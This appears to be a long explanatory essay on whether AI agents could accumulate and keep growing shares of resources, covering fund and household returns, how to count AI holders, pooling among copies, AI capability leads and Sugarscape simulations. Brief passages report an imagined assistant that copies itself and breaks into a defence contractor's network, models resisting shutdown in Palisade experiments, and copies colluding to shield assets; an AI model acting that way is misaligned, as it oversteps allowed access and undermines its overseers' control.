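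A fund's size grows with the square of its manager's perceived skill, as the growth formula gives for β = 0.5. A manager thought to be 1% more skilled ends up managing about 2% more money, so a slight edge stays slight. The edge does last, however, because the manager's income also grows with the square of perceived skill. Competition removes the investors' excess return but not the manager's reward, so an observer who looked only at fund returns would conclude that nobody had an advantage.

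Investors learn slowly about a fund manager's skill because returns are noisy. With the values Berk and Green use, investors give a fund's record as much weight as their initial beliefs only after about 11 years. A fund that beats its benchmark by 10 percentage points grows by about 63% if this happens in its first year, but by only about 23% in its twentieth, because investors then learn less about the manager from one more result.

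Berk and Green chose the average level of skill and its spread so that their model roughly matched how long American funds had survived and how strongly money followed performance. With those values, about 80% of managers can earn more than their fee on the first dollar they manage. That estimate assumes investors are rational. If investors just chase recent winners, the flows are weak evidence of skill. The model also fits the survival of older funds poorly, because its closures decline faster with age than they do in the data.

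Later work partly supports the mechanism. Franzoni and Schmalz (2013), in *Fund Flows in Rational Markets*, argue that risk-averse investors learn more about a manager from performance in a falling market, so they should move more money in response to it. This would explain why fund returns persist longer after market upturns, when flows respond less. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *When Fund Flows Take The Fun (Alpha) Away*, flows reduce later performance most in small, active funds with high expenses, where good investments are costly to find and hard to trade. Both results fit a β below 1 that comes from limited opportunities. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, disputes the model, arguing that it mishandles what happens when investment returns push a fund away from its best size, and proposes one in which investors learn whether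 managers have the skill they claim.

### Households

Among households, richer investors tend to earn higher returns. Either of two mechanisms that Gabaix and colleagues used to explain rapid changes in inequality could be the cause. One is type dependence, in which some people earn more at any level of wealth, as an agent with a constant δ would. The other is scale dependence, in which wealth itself raises the return, which corresponds to a β above 1.

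Bach, Calvet and Sodini (*Rich Pickings*, 2020) examined the holdings of every Swedish household from 2000 to 2007, down to individual bank accounts, securities and properties. Eight years of data are too few to measure average returns reliably, so they used decades of market data to estimate the return each household could expect given the risks of its assets. The table shows some of their estimates for net wealth, as yearly returns above the rate on short-term government debt.

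| Position by net wealth | Average return | Volatility | Average logarithmic return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40th to 50th percentile | 4.5% | 13% | 3.1% |
| 90th to 95th percentile | 5.3% | 11% | 4.4% |
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | 6.6% | 17% | 4.7% |
| Top 0.01% | 8.3% | 33% | 3.0% |

The average return rises with wealth all the way to the top of the distribution. But the logarithmic return, which determines how a typical household's wealth compounds, peaks within the top 1% and then falls to about the level of households in the middle. The 476 or so households in the top 0.01% keep 62% of their gross wealth in private companies, and the risk of holding so few assets cancels their higher average return. Bach and colleagues estimate that over 36 years such households would on average fall behind the government-debt rate by 4.4 percentage points a year, while those in the middle would beat it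 by 2.4 points.

Households at the 99th percentile of wealth earn a logarithmic return 1.6 points a year higher than households in the middle. This gap is somewhat larger than the standard δ of 1% per cycle, but each cycle here lasts a year. Returns alone would take about 43 years to double the richer household's lead.

The very rich can still gain as a group, because a few great successes outweigh many losses. Bach and colleagues calculated how top wealth shares would have changed if all households had saved the same fraction of their wealth and differed only in their returns. The top 1%'s share would have risen by 0.41 percentage points a year, compared with the actual 0.32. The top 0.01%'s share would have risen by 0.19 points a year, compared with the actual 0.25. Membership of the top 1% also changed slowly. Of the households in it in 2000 that still existed in 2007, nearly two thirds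 were still in it.

To separate the effect of wealth itself (scale) from that of personal traits (type), Bach and colleagues compared adult twins living in different households. Twins often differ widely in wealth. When one is in the top 0.5%, the other is outside it 84% of the time. On gross wealth, before subtracting debts, the top 0.01% had expected returns about 4 percentage points a year higher than the middle bracket, and comparing twins with each other left this gap almost unchanged. Scale accounted for 33% of the variation in expected returns on gross wealth and type for 22%. On net wealth, the figures were only 7% and 16%, and the rest was temporary. The method assumes that richer and poorer twins don't differ in anything else linked to returns. If the bolder twin takes more risk and becomes richer because of it, the method counts the effect of boldness as an effect of wealth. Bach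 and colleagues report several checks that support their assumption.

The study found no sign that the rich were better at choosing investments, and attributed their higher returns to taking more market risk. Larger American charitable foundations also earned more than smaller ones over 28 years, and exposure to the stock market fully explained the difference.

In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) used Norwegian tax records from 2004 to 2015 to measure the returns people actually received. The average return rises by 18 percentage points, or 10 after tax, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of net worth. This gap mostly reflects debt, since people at the 10th percentile owe more than they own. When people are ranked by financial wealth alone, the return on that wealth differs by only 1.6 points between the same percentiles, although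 people at the 90th hold about 73 times as much of it as people at the 10th.

The evidence for type dependence is stronger. Observable differences, such as wealth, age and exposure to risk, explained about a third of the variation in returns on net worth. Allowing for a permanent advantage or disadvantage in each person's returns raised this to half, and these individual effects had a standard deviation of about 5 points a year. Some people persistently earned more on insured bank deposits, which carry no risk, so their higher returns were not compensation for it. Fagereng and colleagues conclude that returns depend on financial knowledge and business talent as well as risk.

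Much of the disagreement comes from measurement. In their Norwegian study, Fagereng and colleagues divide a private company's profits by its value for tax purposes. If that value is too low, the return looks too high, mainly for the rich, who own most private companies. They acknowledge the problem and also try a measure based on market prices. Bach and colleagues valued private companies by comparison with listed ones. They also counted free banking services as part of the return on deposits, which raises the measured returns of poorer households. Fagereng and colleagues object that Norwegian banks charge separately for many such services.

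The two studies also treat luck differently. Bach and colleagues argue that average actual returns over a few years are a biased and noisy measure of lasting differences. For example, if yearly luck had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 11-year average returns of equally able people would still have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Fagereng and colleagues reply that a model of expected returns assigns the same average return to everyone who holds a given share, however well they time their purchases, and so rules out some kinds of skill in advance. Norwegians also hold far fewer shares and funds than Swedes, so stock market risk could explain less of the variation in Norway.

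### Why the three kinds of data disagree

Firm sizes are consistent with β near 1, Berk and Green's model of funds behaves like β = 0.5, and household returns suggest a β above 1 for all but the richest. One reason for the difference is that the fund results measure returns above a benchmark, while most of the extra return that rich Swedish households earn is a reward for risk that the benchmark already includes. A household can put ten times as much money into an index fund without noticeably moving share prices, but a manager who buys ten times as much of one underpriced company pushes up its price. A rich household could therefore hold only funds that never beat the market and still grow its wealth faster than a poorer household that keeps its savings in the bank.

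By the same reasoning, an AI agent's β would depend on the source of its edge. An edge from accepting more market risk could persist even if the agent's budget grew much larger, although the added volatility might cancel the gain, as it does for the richest Swedes. An edge from spotting rare opportunities would shrink as the budget outgrew them. Firms fall in between because they can add products and sites when existing ones stop growing, but employee counts do not measure what each addition earns.

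The human data also describe holders that are small relative to the economy. The richest 476 Swedish households held 5.6% of the country's net wealth, or about 0.01% each, and no firm in Axtell's 1997 data employed much more than 1% of the workers counted. In the 1,000-agent case, the biased agent starts with 0.1% of all resources and might approach half. Long before then, its purchases would raise the prices it paid, so its β could fall well below any value measured while it was small.

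## What counts as one holder

Households and firms are fairly easy to count, but "an AI agent" can mean one running program, a long-lived service or thousands of copies of the same model. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies consult models from other companies, and one of the systems involved connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time federal investigators arrive, some of the models are gone, and nobody can tell which was responsible or even how many AI agents took part.

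Resources held by AI agents are hard to assign because four units could count as the holder. The first is an instance, which is one running copy of a model with its own context and task. The second is a persistent deployment, which keeps its memory and accounts between sessions. The third is a lineage, which includes all instances of a model and the successor models that inherit its traits or holdings. The fourth is the owner, the person or firm that legally holds the assets.

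| Unit | What carries resources into the next cycle | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Its context, while the session lasts | The end of the session |
| Persistent deployment | Stored memory, accounts, permissions and reputation | Shutdown, or loss of its memory and accounts |
| Lineage | Model weights, and deployments that move to a successor model | Retirement without a successor, or customers' departure to other providers |
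| Owner | Legal title | Sale, bankruptcy or death |

Most instances end too soon to accumulate much. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session on the company's platform for hosted agents starts with a blank context by default, and anything the agent has built up disappears when the session ends. Even with a δ of 1% per hourly cycle, an instance that ran for a day would gain only 27% on its rivals.

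A deployment can last much longer. Anthropic lets operators attach a memory store, a collection of text documents that the agent reads and edits as files. Databricks' *Agent memory* describes a similar service that uses a database. Memory can also make later work more productive. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a customer reports that its document-checking agents used shared memory to recognise common problems, which sped up the work by 30%. This testimonial comes from a product announcement, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

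Techzine reports that developers can export and manage an agent's memory files, so the operator decides what the agent remembers. According to i-SCOOP, developers can also run the same agent for everyone while giving each user a separate memory store. These deployments share a model and instructions but no accumulated memory.

A deployment can continue after its model is replaced, with the new model taking over the same accounts, memory and money. In 2026 the automation company Make warned customers that workflows using Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after June 15 unless they switched to a newer model (*Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). Arbel and colleagues compare such replacements to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced one by one, and say that no simple rule settles when the original agent is gone. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026),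 a benchmark for deployed agents, includes prompts that ask an agent to name itself without mentioning its ancestry, or to name only its immediate predecessor. A correct answer shows that the agent has a record of its history, but not that it has its predecessor's goals.

Retiring a model could interrupt slow accumulation. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 1 September 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026. Ignoring chance, a δ of 1% would raise an agent's share from 0.1% to only 3.7% in one year of daily cycles. The share would then keep growing as before if the model's successor inherited both the holdings and the bias, but would stop rising if it inherited only the holdings.

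Retirement also doesn't have to be final. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but The Decoder reports that the company made an exception and kept the model available to paying users.

A change of provider affects the units differently. Suppose a company's deployment holds 5% of all resources, and the company moves it to another provider's model. The deployment and the company still hold 5%, but that share now counts toward a different lineage, even though no money has moved. Sharp and colleagues warn that proprietary models make customers dependent on a provider's platform, and that dependence could make such moves less common.

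Counting holders by agent will often give a different total than counting them by owner. Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab suggests in MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* that one person could have five or ten agents.

### How the unit changes the answer

Suppose 10,000 instances each hold 0.01% of all resources. The Herfindahl index is 0.0001, the lowest possible for that number of holders. If all the instances belong to one lineage, the index by lineage is 1. If they belong to three lineages of 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 instances, the index by lineage is 0.46, well above the 0.18 threshold for a highly concentrated market. If 10,000 different people own one instance each, the index by owner is still 0.0001.

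The unit also affects whether anyone notices a growing share. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 instances belong to a lineage with a δ of 1%. Like the 100 biased agents among 1,000, they reach half of the total after about 220 cycles. Each instance then holds only 0.05%, so an observer looking for one unusually rich agent would find none. The index by instance has risen only from 0.0001 to 0.0003.

New agents might not reduce the largest lineage's share of holdings, because some of them may belong to that lineage. In the two-type network model, newcomers dilute existing holdings, but if neither type has an advantage, each type's long-run share equals its share of newcomers. A lineage that supplied 60% of new agents would therefore end up with 60% of all holdings without any acquisitive bias, even as each older member's share shrank.

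### When to add holdings together

The clearest reason to add agents' holdings together is that one party controls them. An owner who can redirect every agent's budget has the power of one large holder, whatever the agents' goals. The same is true of a lead agent that sets its subagents' budgets. A model provider usually has less control, because it can change or withdraw the model its customers' agents run on but cannot spend the agents' money.

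Agents under separate control might still act together if they share goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. But suppose both are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna might then confess to Betty's offences, or transfer her assets to Betty so that a court could not seize them. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. By the same reasoning, two AI agents' holdings should be counted together if each would give up its own resources to help the other.

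Agents whose goals are worded identically can still be rivals. Arbel and colleagues call a goal indexical if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. If a thousand copies of a shopping agent each sought the best price for its own user, they would compete for the same cheap goods.

There is only indirect evidence on whether current models care about their copies. In experiments by Palisade Research, some models resisted shutdown more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But this wording also made the shutdown sound permanent, which could have caused the increase. A more direct test would vary only whether other copies were still running.

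Similar behaviour is a much weaker reason to add up holdings. Copies of one model in a betting market may all back the same outcome without communicating. Their combined holdings show how much money is likely to be bet the same way, but not how much any one actor could direct towards a purpose. Arbel and colleagues also point out that instances with different goals can behave alike, and that a shared goal can lead to different behaviour.

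### Whether copies would act as one

The debate about copies began with whole brain emulations, hypothetical software models of particular human brains. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold on such tasks. The group could also try different training methods on thousands of copies and keep the best results.

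Copies might develop different values as their experiences diverge. To prevent this, Shulman proposes replacing each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. In a market where wages have fallen to the cost of running an emulation, a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage of copies outbid the others for computing power, even if it had no bias toward acquiring resources.

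In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects copies of an emulated human mind to cooperate closely, but not to merge into one actor. He calls all the copies of one original human a clan. He expects emulations to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins, and clans to raise money, accept legal liability and negotiate over work as units. He also expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. If those clans shared all wages equally, the Herfindahl index by clan would be 0.001. If only five lineages did all the work, it would be at least 0.2.

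Hanson answers Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also develop different values, and finding and removing those differences could be expensive. Resetting every copy to one state avoids this problem, but the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Even copies with identical values may not coordinate well. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better, but sees no reason to expect the same at much larger scales.

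He also expects other institutions to resist clans. In another Overcoming Bias post, he argues that industrial economies had to weaken family clans so that people could change jobs, move to cities and treat outsiders fairly. Firms and cities of emulations would likewise watch for favouritism among copies and avoid relying too much on one clan.

The case for treating copies of a language model as one actor is weakest for the copies that hold the most resources. Instances resemble Shulman's copies in that they start from the same weights and, by default, a blank context, but an instance that starts afresh every time keeps nothing. The deployments that keep money and reputation also tend to have long memories, so they are the most likely to diverge in the way Hanson describes.

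Arbel and colleagues propose using control of resources to identify which agents belong together. Under their plan, humans would own "algorithmic corporations" run by AI systems. Each corporation could hold property and make contracts, and would have a digital certificate needed to spend its assets. The AI managers would have reason to share access only with systems that had the same goals, and corporations whose managers chose badly would tend to run out of money. It would then be natural to count each corporation as one holder. However, if agents care about their copies, the plan works only when those copies are inside the same corporation. If copies ran several corporations and favoured one another, the problem of Anna and Betty would return.

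### What copies gain by pooling

Copies that share their results can grow their holdings faster even if none of them is better at earning. Suppose each holder's average holdings grow at a rate of μ per cycle, with volatility σ. Its long-run logarithmic growth is μ − σ²/2, because a loss outweighs an equal percentage gain, as in the yard-sale model. If n equal holders combine their budgets after every cycle and divide the total equally, each receives the average of n results.

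Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, show how this reduces volatility. If the correlation between any two holders' results is ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²·[1 + (n−1)ρ]/n.

Replacing σ² with this expression gives the pool's long-run growth. Subtracting the growth of a holder on its own leaves a gain of

(σ²/2)·(1−ρ)·(1−1/n)

per cycle. The table gives the gain for σ = 0.1.

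| Holders in the pool | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.13% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.45% | 0.23% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.10% |

With 100 independent holders, pooling is worth five times as much as a bias of 0.1%. If the holders' results have a correlation of 0.8, the two are worth about the same. Copies of one model may well make the same mistakes, which would raise the correlation, but copies that serve unrelated customers could have fairly independent results. Most of the gain comes from the first few members, so a pool of 100 would gain little by expanding.

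The gain from pooling is relative to a typical lone holder, and Peters and Adamou note that pooling leaves expected holdings unchanged. A pool does not at first gain on the combined holdings of many separate agents, because that total also averages out their luck. It gains later, once a few lucky agents dominate the total. A rough calculation suggests that if 100 of 1,000 agents pool, with independent results and no bias for any agent, the pool's share of all holdings typically rises from 10% to 50% in about 2,400 cycles. This takes about five times as long if all 1,000 agents' results have a correlation of 0.8.

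Pooling with weaker partners can leave an agent worse off. Under Peters and Adamou's condition for unequal members, an agent with an edge of δ benefits from joining otherwise identical agents with no edge and independent results only if δ is below σ²/2, which is 0.5% here. An agent with δ = 0.1% should join, but the standard agent, with δ = 1%, should not. The standard agent could still pool with its own copies, because they have the same edge. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) finds that when members differ and share only with their neighbours in a network, the result also depends on the network's structure.

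These formulas assume that pooling is free and growth has no limit. Fees of 0.1% per cycle would cancel the gain at ρ = 0.8. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) cautions that the underlying model is less suitable where resources or space limit growth, as they might for a pool that holds a large share of the total.

When agents pool their resources and divide them each cycle, a member that has just had a good cycle can raise its expected holdings by leaving before the next division. Shared goals or an enforceable contract could keep it in the pool. A company that runs all its agents from one budget avoids the problem, because the agents have no separate balances to take away. The budget compounds as a whole, so it makes sense to count it as one holder even if the agents pursue different goals.

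## Whether competition would erode an AI agent's advantage

In human economies, large holders of resources often lose their advantage because good opportunities run out or because rivals copy them. AI agents might be able to avoid running out of opportunities, since an organisation made of software can copy its best worker as often as it likes. They might suffer more from being copied, since rivals can often buy the same model.

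### Arguments that an advantage would last

*If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, a 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that one company would eventually own everything worth owning. It imagines that everyone gets powerful AI at the same moment and tells it to earn the highest possible return. The argument has four premises:

- Some agents get ahead early, largely because they happen to try better ideas first.
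- The best markets become almost impossible to enter. A leading chip factory needs enormous capital, years of know-how and scarce supplies, and its owner sets prices just low enough to keep others out.
- Only an agent with high earnings elsewhere can force its way into such a market or merge with a company already there, so the fastest-growing agent takes over one market after another.
- An agent can copy itself whenever it needs more attention, so it never becomes too big to run well.

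The essay treats the last premise as the key difference from human companies. But copying removes only one cause of slower growth. However well the agent manages itself, the returns-to-scale exponent β can still fall below 1 because opportunities run out. An agent that always expands into the best remaining market enters worse and worse ones, where smaller rivals can also invest. To keep outgrowing them, it must earn a higher return than they do on the money it reinvests. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premises about entry barriers.

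Suppose ordinary budgets grow by 5% per cycle, and one of 1,000 equal agents starts in a protected market where money grows by 6%. Any money that doesn't fit in that market grows by 5%. The table, which leaves out luck, shows that the size of the protected market matters as much as the protection.

| Size of the protected market | Lead over each rival after 1,000 cycles | Cycles to half of the total |
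|---|---|---|
| Grows as fast as the agent | 13,000 times | 730 |
| Grows by 5% per cycle | 11 times | about 100,000 |
| Never grows | 1.2 times | never |

The essay also weakens its case for barriers. It concedes that AI may quickly reproduce anything clever humans have built, and that agents can get around a monopoly on a raw material such as copper, for example by finding new deposits. It maintains that none of this stops the trend, but does not explain why the leader would keep growing faster once its know-how lost its value.

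Mergers could create a single company without making any owner richer. If all 1,000 agents merged on fair terms, one company would control everything, but each original owner would still have 0.1% of it. The essay describes a final company with many shareholders and attributes their unequal holdings to early luck.

Another argument is that shares of wealth will stop changing, not that one holder will take everything. Most income today comes from labour, and no investor can own the next generation of workers. If machines did all the work for less than a person needs to live on, income would come from machines, land, natural resources and ideas, all of which investors can own. Anyone who reinvested everything would then keep the same share of a growing total, so a holder with 1% of the world's resources might keep 1% for a very long time.

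This argument assumes that holders can own whatever produces new resources, that owners control what their property produces, and that some of them reinvest nearly all of it. The first assumption matters most, because it removes the labour income that lets people without property catch up, but it is still far from true. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, puts capital's share of income in developed economies at 30% to 35%, which leaves about two thirds for labour.

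Even if all three assumptions held, an agent with 0.1% of the total would keep 0.1%. Its share would grow only if it spent a smaller fraction of its budget than the others did. Suppose that 999 agents each spend 1% of their budgets per cycle on their owners' needs while one reinvests everything. That agent has a δ of about 0.01. Competition does not erode this advantage, because the agent earns the same return as its rivals and has no excess return for them to compete away. They could match it only by spending less on their owners' needs, which are what the money is for. The advantage would end as soon as the agent's owner began withdrawing its profits every month.

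### Arguments that competition would erode it

An agent's strategy is usually easier to copy than a factory. A rival can observe its trades, hire the person who wrote its prompts, or give the same model the same task and get a similar plan. If ten agents notice that an item sells for 10 more in one market than in another, their purchases raise the lower price and their sales reduce the higher one, until the difference barely covers the cost of trading. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* predicts that highly capable agents will reach similar conclusions about which investments are good.

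As a method spreads, profits move to whatever remains scarce. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong applies this reasoning to AI models. If the best model's lead over the others has shrunk from 26% to 6%, he argues, models are becoming a commodity, and profits will go to companies that can use them to exploit a customer's own data. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the index they are calculated from has no natural zero.

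### How long leads in AI have lasted

That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Between February 2024 and mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

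A company can keep its lead as its newer models overtake its older ones. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 in March 2026 and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April, with no other company's model in between. The two models' margins of error overlap almost entirely, so some changes at the top may be noise. Epoch AI also reports that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

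How much an agent gains from a seven-week lead depends on the length of a cycle. With δ = 1%, daily cycles and no luck, an agent that lost its edge after seven weeks would have 1.6 times as much as each rival, or 0.16% of the total. With hourly cycles it would have about 99% of the total, but only if it kept finding enough new opportunities. A lead on the index is also a poor guide to δ, since a few extra points might raise δ a lot in one line of work and not at all in another.

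Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long an agent can profit from a better model that its rivals cannot use. The table gives estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The June 2026 figure comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) and uses an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis.

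| Measure | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, one model | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would overstate the gap.

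Old capabilities also become cheap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The best models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed frontier models by a year or less. Epoch AI concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its level of capability stayed fixed.

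A leader can keep its advantage even if competitors follow at a steady lag. If open models always trail by four months, each capability loses its value quickly, but whoever has the best closed model is always ahead. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the closed model Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance, others work out how and close the gap, and then a new advance opens another. If the same company made every advance, it could be ahead most of the time even though others kept catching up.

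### When a lead feeds on itself

Sytsma's report models competition between two economic blocs, in which the follower either catches up with the leader or falls further behind. It calls the second outcome a decisive economic advantage, in which the leader's early gains reinforce themselves until the follower cannot restore the balance. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, AI use, and hardware, and some versions also track a separate gap in other capital.

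If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the main equations can be written as

dx/dt = −a·x + b·z

dz/dt = c·x − d·z,

where x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, both in logarithms. Imitation and other forces close the gaps at rates a and d. Wider use improves the technology at rate b, for example by producing data, and better technology encourages wider use at rate c. If a and d are positive, the gaps close when a·d is greater than b·c, and grow when it is smaller.

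Suppose a and d are both 0.2 per year, so either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If b and c are both 0.1, each gap slows the other's closing, and they take seven years to halve. If b and c are both 0.3, the gaps double every seven years, even though neither would grow alone. If a is negative because better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, the gaps grow whatever the other values are.

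A shortage of hardware limits how much AI the leader can use, but it can also protect the leader. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use, which improves the technology and raises income again. The gaps then grow if

b·m > a·(h − m),

where h is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself and m measures how strongly extra income speeds up hardware growth. Sytsma chose values of m to represent additional investment of between 0.3% and 10% of output a year. With a and h at 0.2, b must exceed 0.6 if the investment is 5% of output and 3.8 if it is 1%. The report considers values of b only up to 1, so this kind of divergence requires investment on a very large scale.

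Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and the other values drawn at random. The gap closed in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusted. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The report draws the parameter *a* evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, so about five eighths of the runs start with self-reinforcing technology and must diverge. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases with a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, about 5%, reached that gap. The lower limit of −0.5 rests on the assumptions that half of all software progress matters for quality and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up never spreads. Sytsma presents the results as a map of possible outcomes, not a forecast.

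The cause of a lead also affects whether anyone can reverse it. In further simulations, the follower responded only once the leader had five times its income. The strongest response restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its learning. It prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but only 12% of cases with it.

The model fits agents less well than it fits countries. In the model, each bloc has its own technology and no third bloc can enter, whereas agents with different owners rent AI models and chips from the same few suppliers. A rival can switch to a better AI model on the day it goes on sale, so the parameter a is probably much higher between agents than between countries. The model might fit competition between the companies that supply AI models, and therefore between lineages, somewhat better.

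Sytsma also keeps the rate of imitation constant as the gap widens, but notes that if larger gaps led to faster imitation, the gap could stabilise at a very large size instead of growing endlessly. Sytsma assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly and reliably pursues its operators' objectives. The second assumption excludes an agent that gathers resources for its own purposes.

### Which advantages could compound

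An advantage supports compounding only if it is hard for rivals to obtain and raises the return on reinvested gains as well as on the original budget.

| Advantage | How a rival could obtain it | Whether it would help a much larger holder |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy or prompts | Copy them, or rediscover them with the same model | Only until the opportunity runs out |
| A better model | Buy access, or wait for an equivalent | Yes, while others lack access |
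| Chips and energy | Buy them, if suppliers have any left | Yes, if the holder can keep getting more on better terms |
| Land or minerals | Buy them, or find a substitute | Only up to the amount it owns |
| Exclusive data | Collect its own | Yes, if more business produces more useful data |
| Licence or other legal privilege | Persuade the authority to grant another | Only for activities that the privilege covers |

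The scarcity of chips alone would not sustain an agent's advantage. If everyone expects chips to become more valuable, their price already reflects this, and a buyer earns an ordinary return. An agent that put its whole budget into chips just before their price unexpectedly tripled would increase its share from 0.1% to 0.3%, but would then grow no faster than anyone else.

Chips could support compounding if suppliers rationed them and favoured their largest customers. Computing power is already very unequally distributed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later made the open-weight model that trails the closed frontier in cybersecurity by only six to seven months. Extra computing power has so far given leaders an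 advantage of only months, perhaps because followers can learn from their published models. Followers could find this harder if a leader kept its best model for its own use. The LessWrong essay suggests that having powerful AI first might be the largest starting advantage.

Exclusive data is the most plausible source of compounding for an ordinary deployed agent, since serving more customers can produce data that improves the agent and attracts still more customers. Sytsma's model describes this loop between use and quality, which works only if new data keeps improving the agent faster than rivals learn the same things. Inside a company, an agent could gain a similar advantage from a rule that bases each month's compute quota on the previous month's use. Rivals could not overcome that advantage by copying the agent, but the company could quickly change the rule.

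## Simulated societies in which agents gather and keep resources

In a simulated society, a researcher can change one rule, such as whether children inherit, and run the simulation again. The best-known example is Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell of the Brookings Institution described in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. Researchers have since put language models into similar worlds. Agents in these worlds often end up with very unequal holdings, but those holdings rarely help them gather more.

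### How Sugarscape becomes unequal

Sugarscape is a 50-by-50 grid of squares. American University's *Sugarscape* describes two peaks where each square can hold 4 units of sugar, a valley of scarce sugar between them, and a desert around them. At each step, an agent looks along its row and column as far as its vision allows, moves to the free square with the most sugar, and takes all of it. It burns a fixed amount, called its metabolism, and stores the rest. An agent that runs out of sugar dies. Sugar grows back at a set rate.

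JuliaDynamics' *Sugarscape* gives the settings for the book's experiment on wealth. Each of the 250 agents starts with 5 to 25 units, sees 1 to 6 squares, uses 1 to 4 units per step and lives for 60 to 100 steps. When an agent dies, a new one with random traits replaces it. Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality* replicates the experiment, and its distribution settles after about 200 steps. A quarter of the agents then hold less than about 10 units and half hold less than about 20, while a few hold far more.

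An agent's wealth is its starting sugar plus everything it has harvested, minus everything it has burned. Stored sugar protects the agent from starvation but doesn't improve its vision or increase its next harvest. In the growth rule dw/dt = r·w^β, this corresponds to β = 0. Even an agent that found 4 units of sugar and burned 1 at each step for 100 steps would die with only about 325. *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics* (2018) notes that the wealth distribution does not follow a Pareto law exactly, and this limit on accumulation may be why.

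### Ability, luck and inheritance

*The Gods of Sugarscape* (Peterson, 1996) reports that the richest agents tend to have good vision, a low metabolism and a long life. Age differences alone would produce substantial inequality, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.35, if all agents started with nothing, saved the same amount per step and died only of old age, at 60 to 100 steps.

Stevenson (2021), in *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Simple Artificial Societies*, removed differences in ability by giving every agent the same vision and metabolism, and spread the sugar evenly over the grid. In one stable society, the Gini coefficient was still 0.69, although the average agent held less than one unit of sugar.

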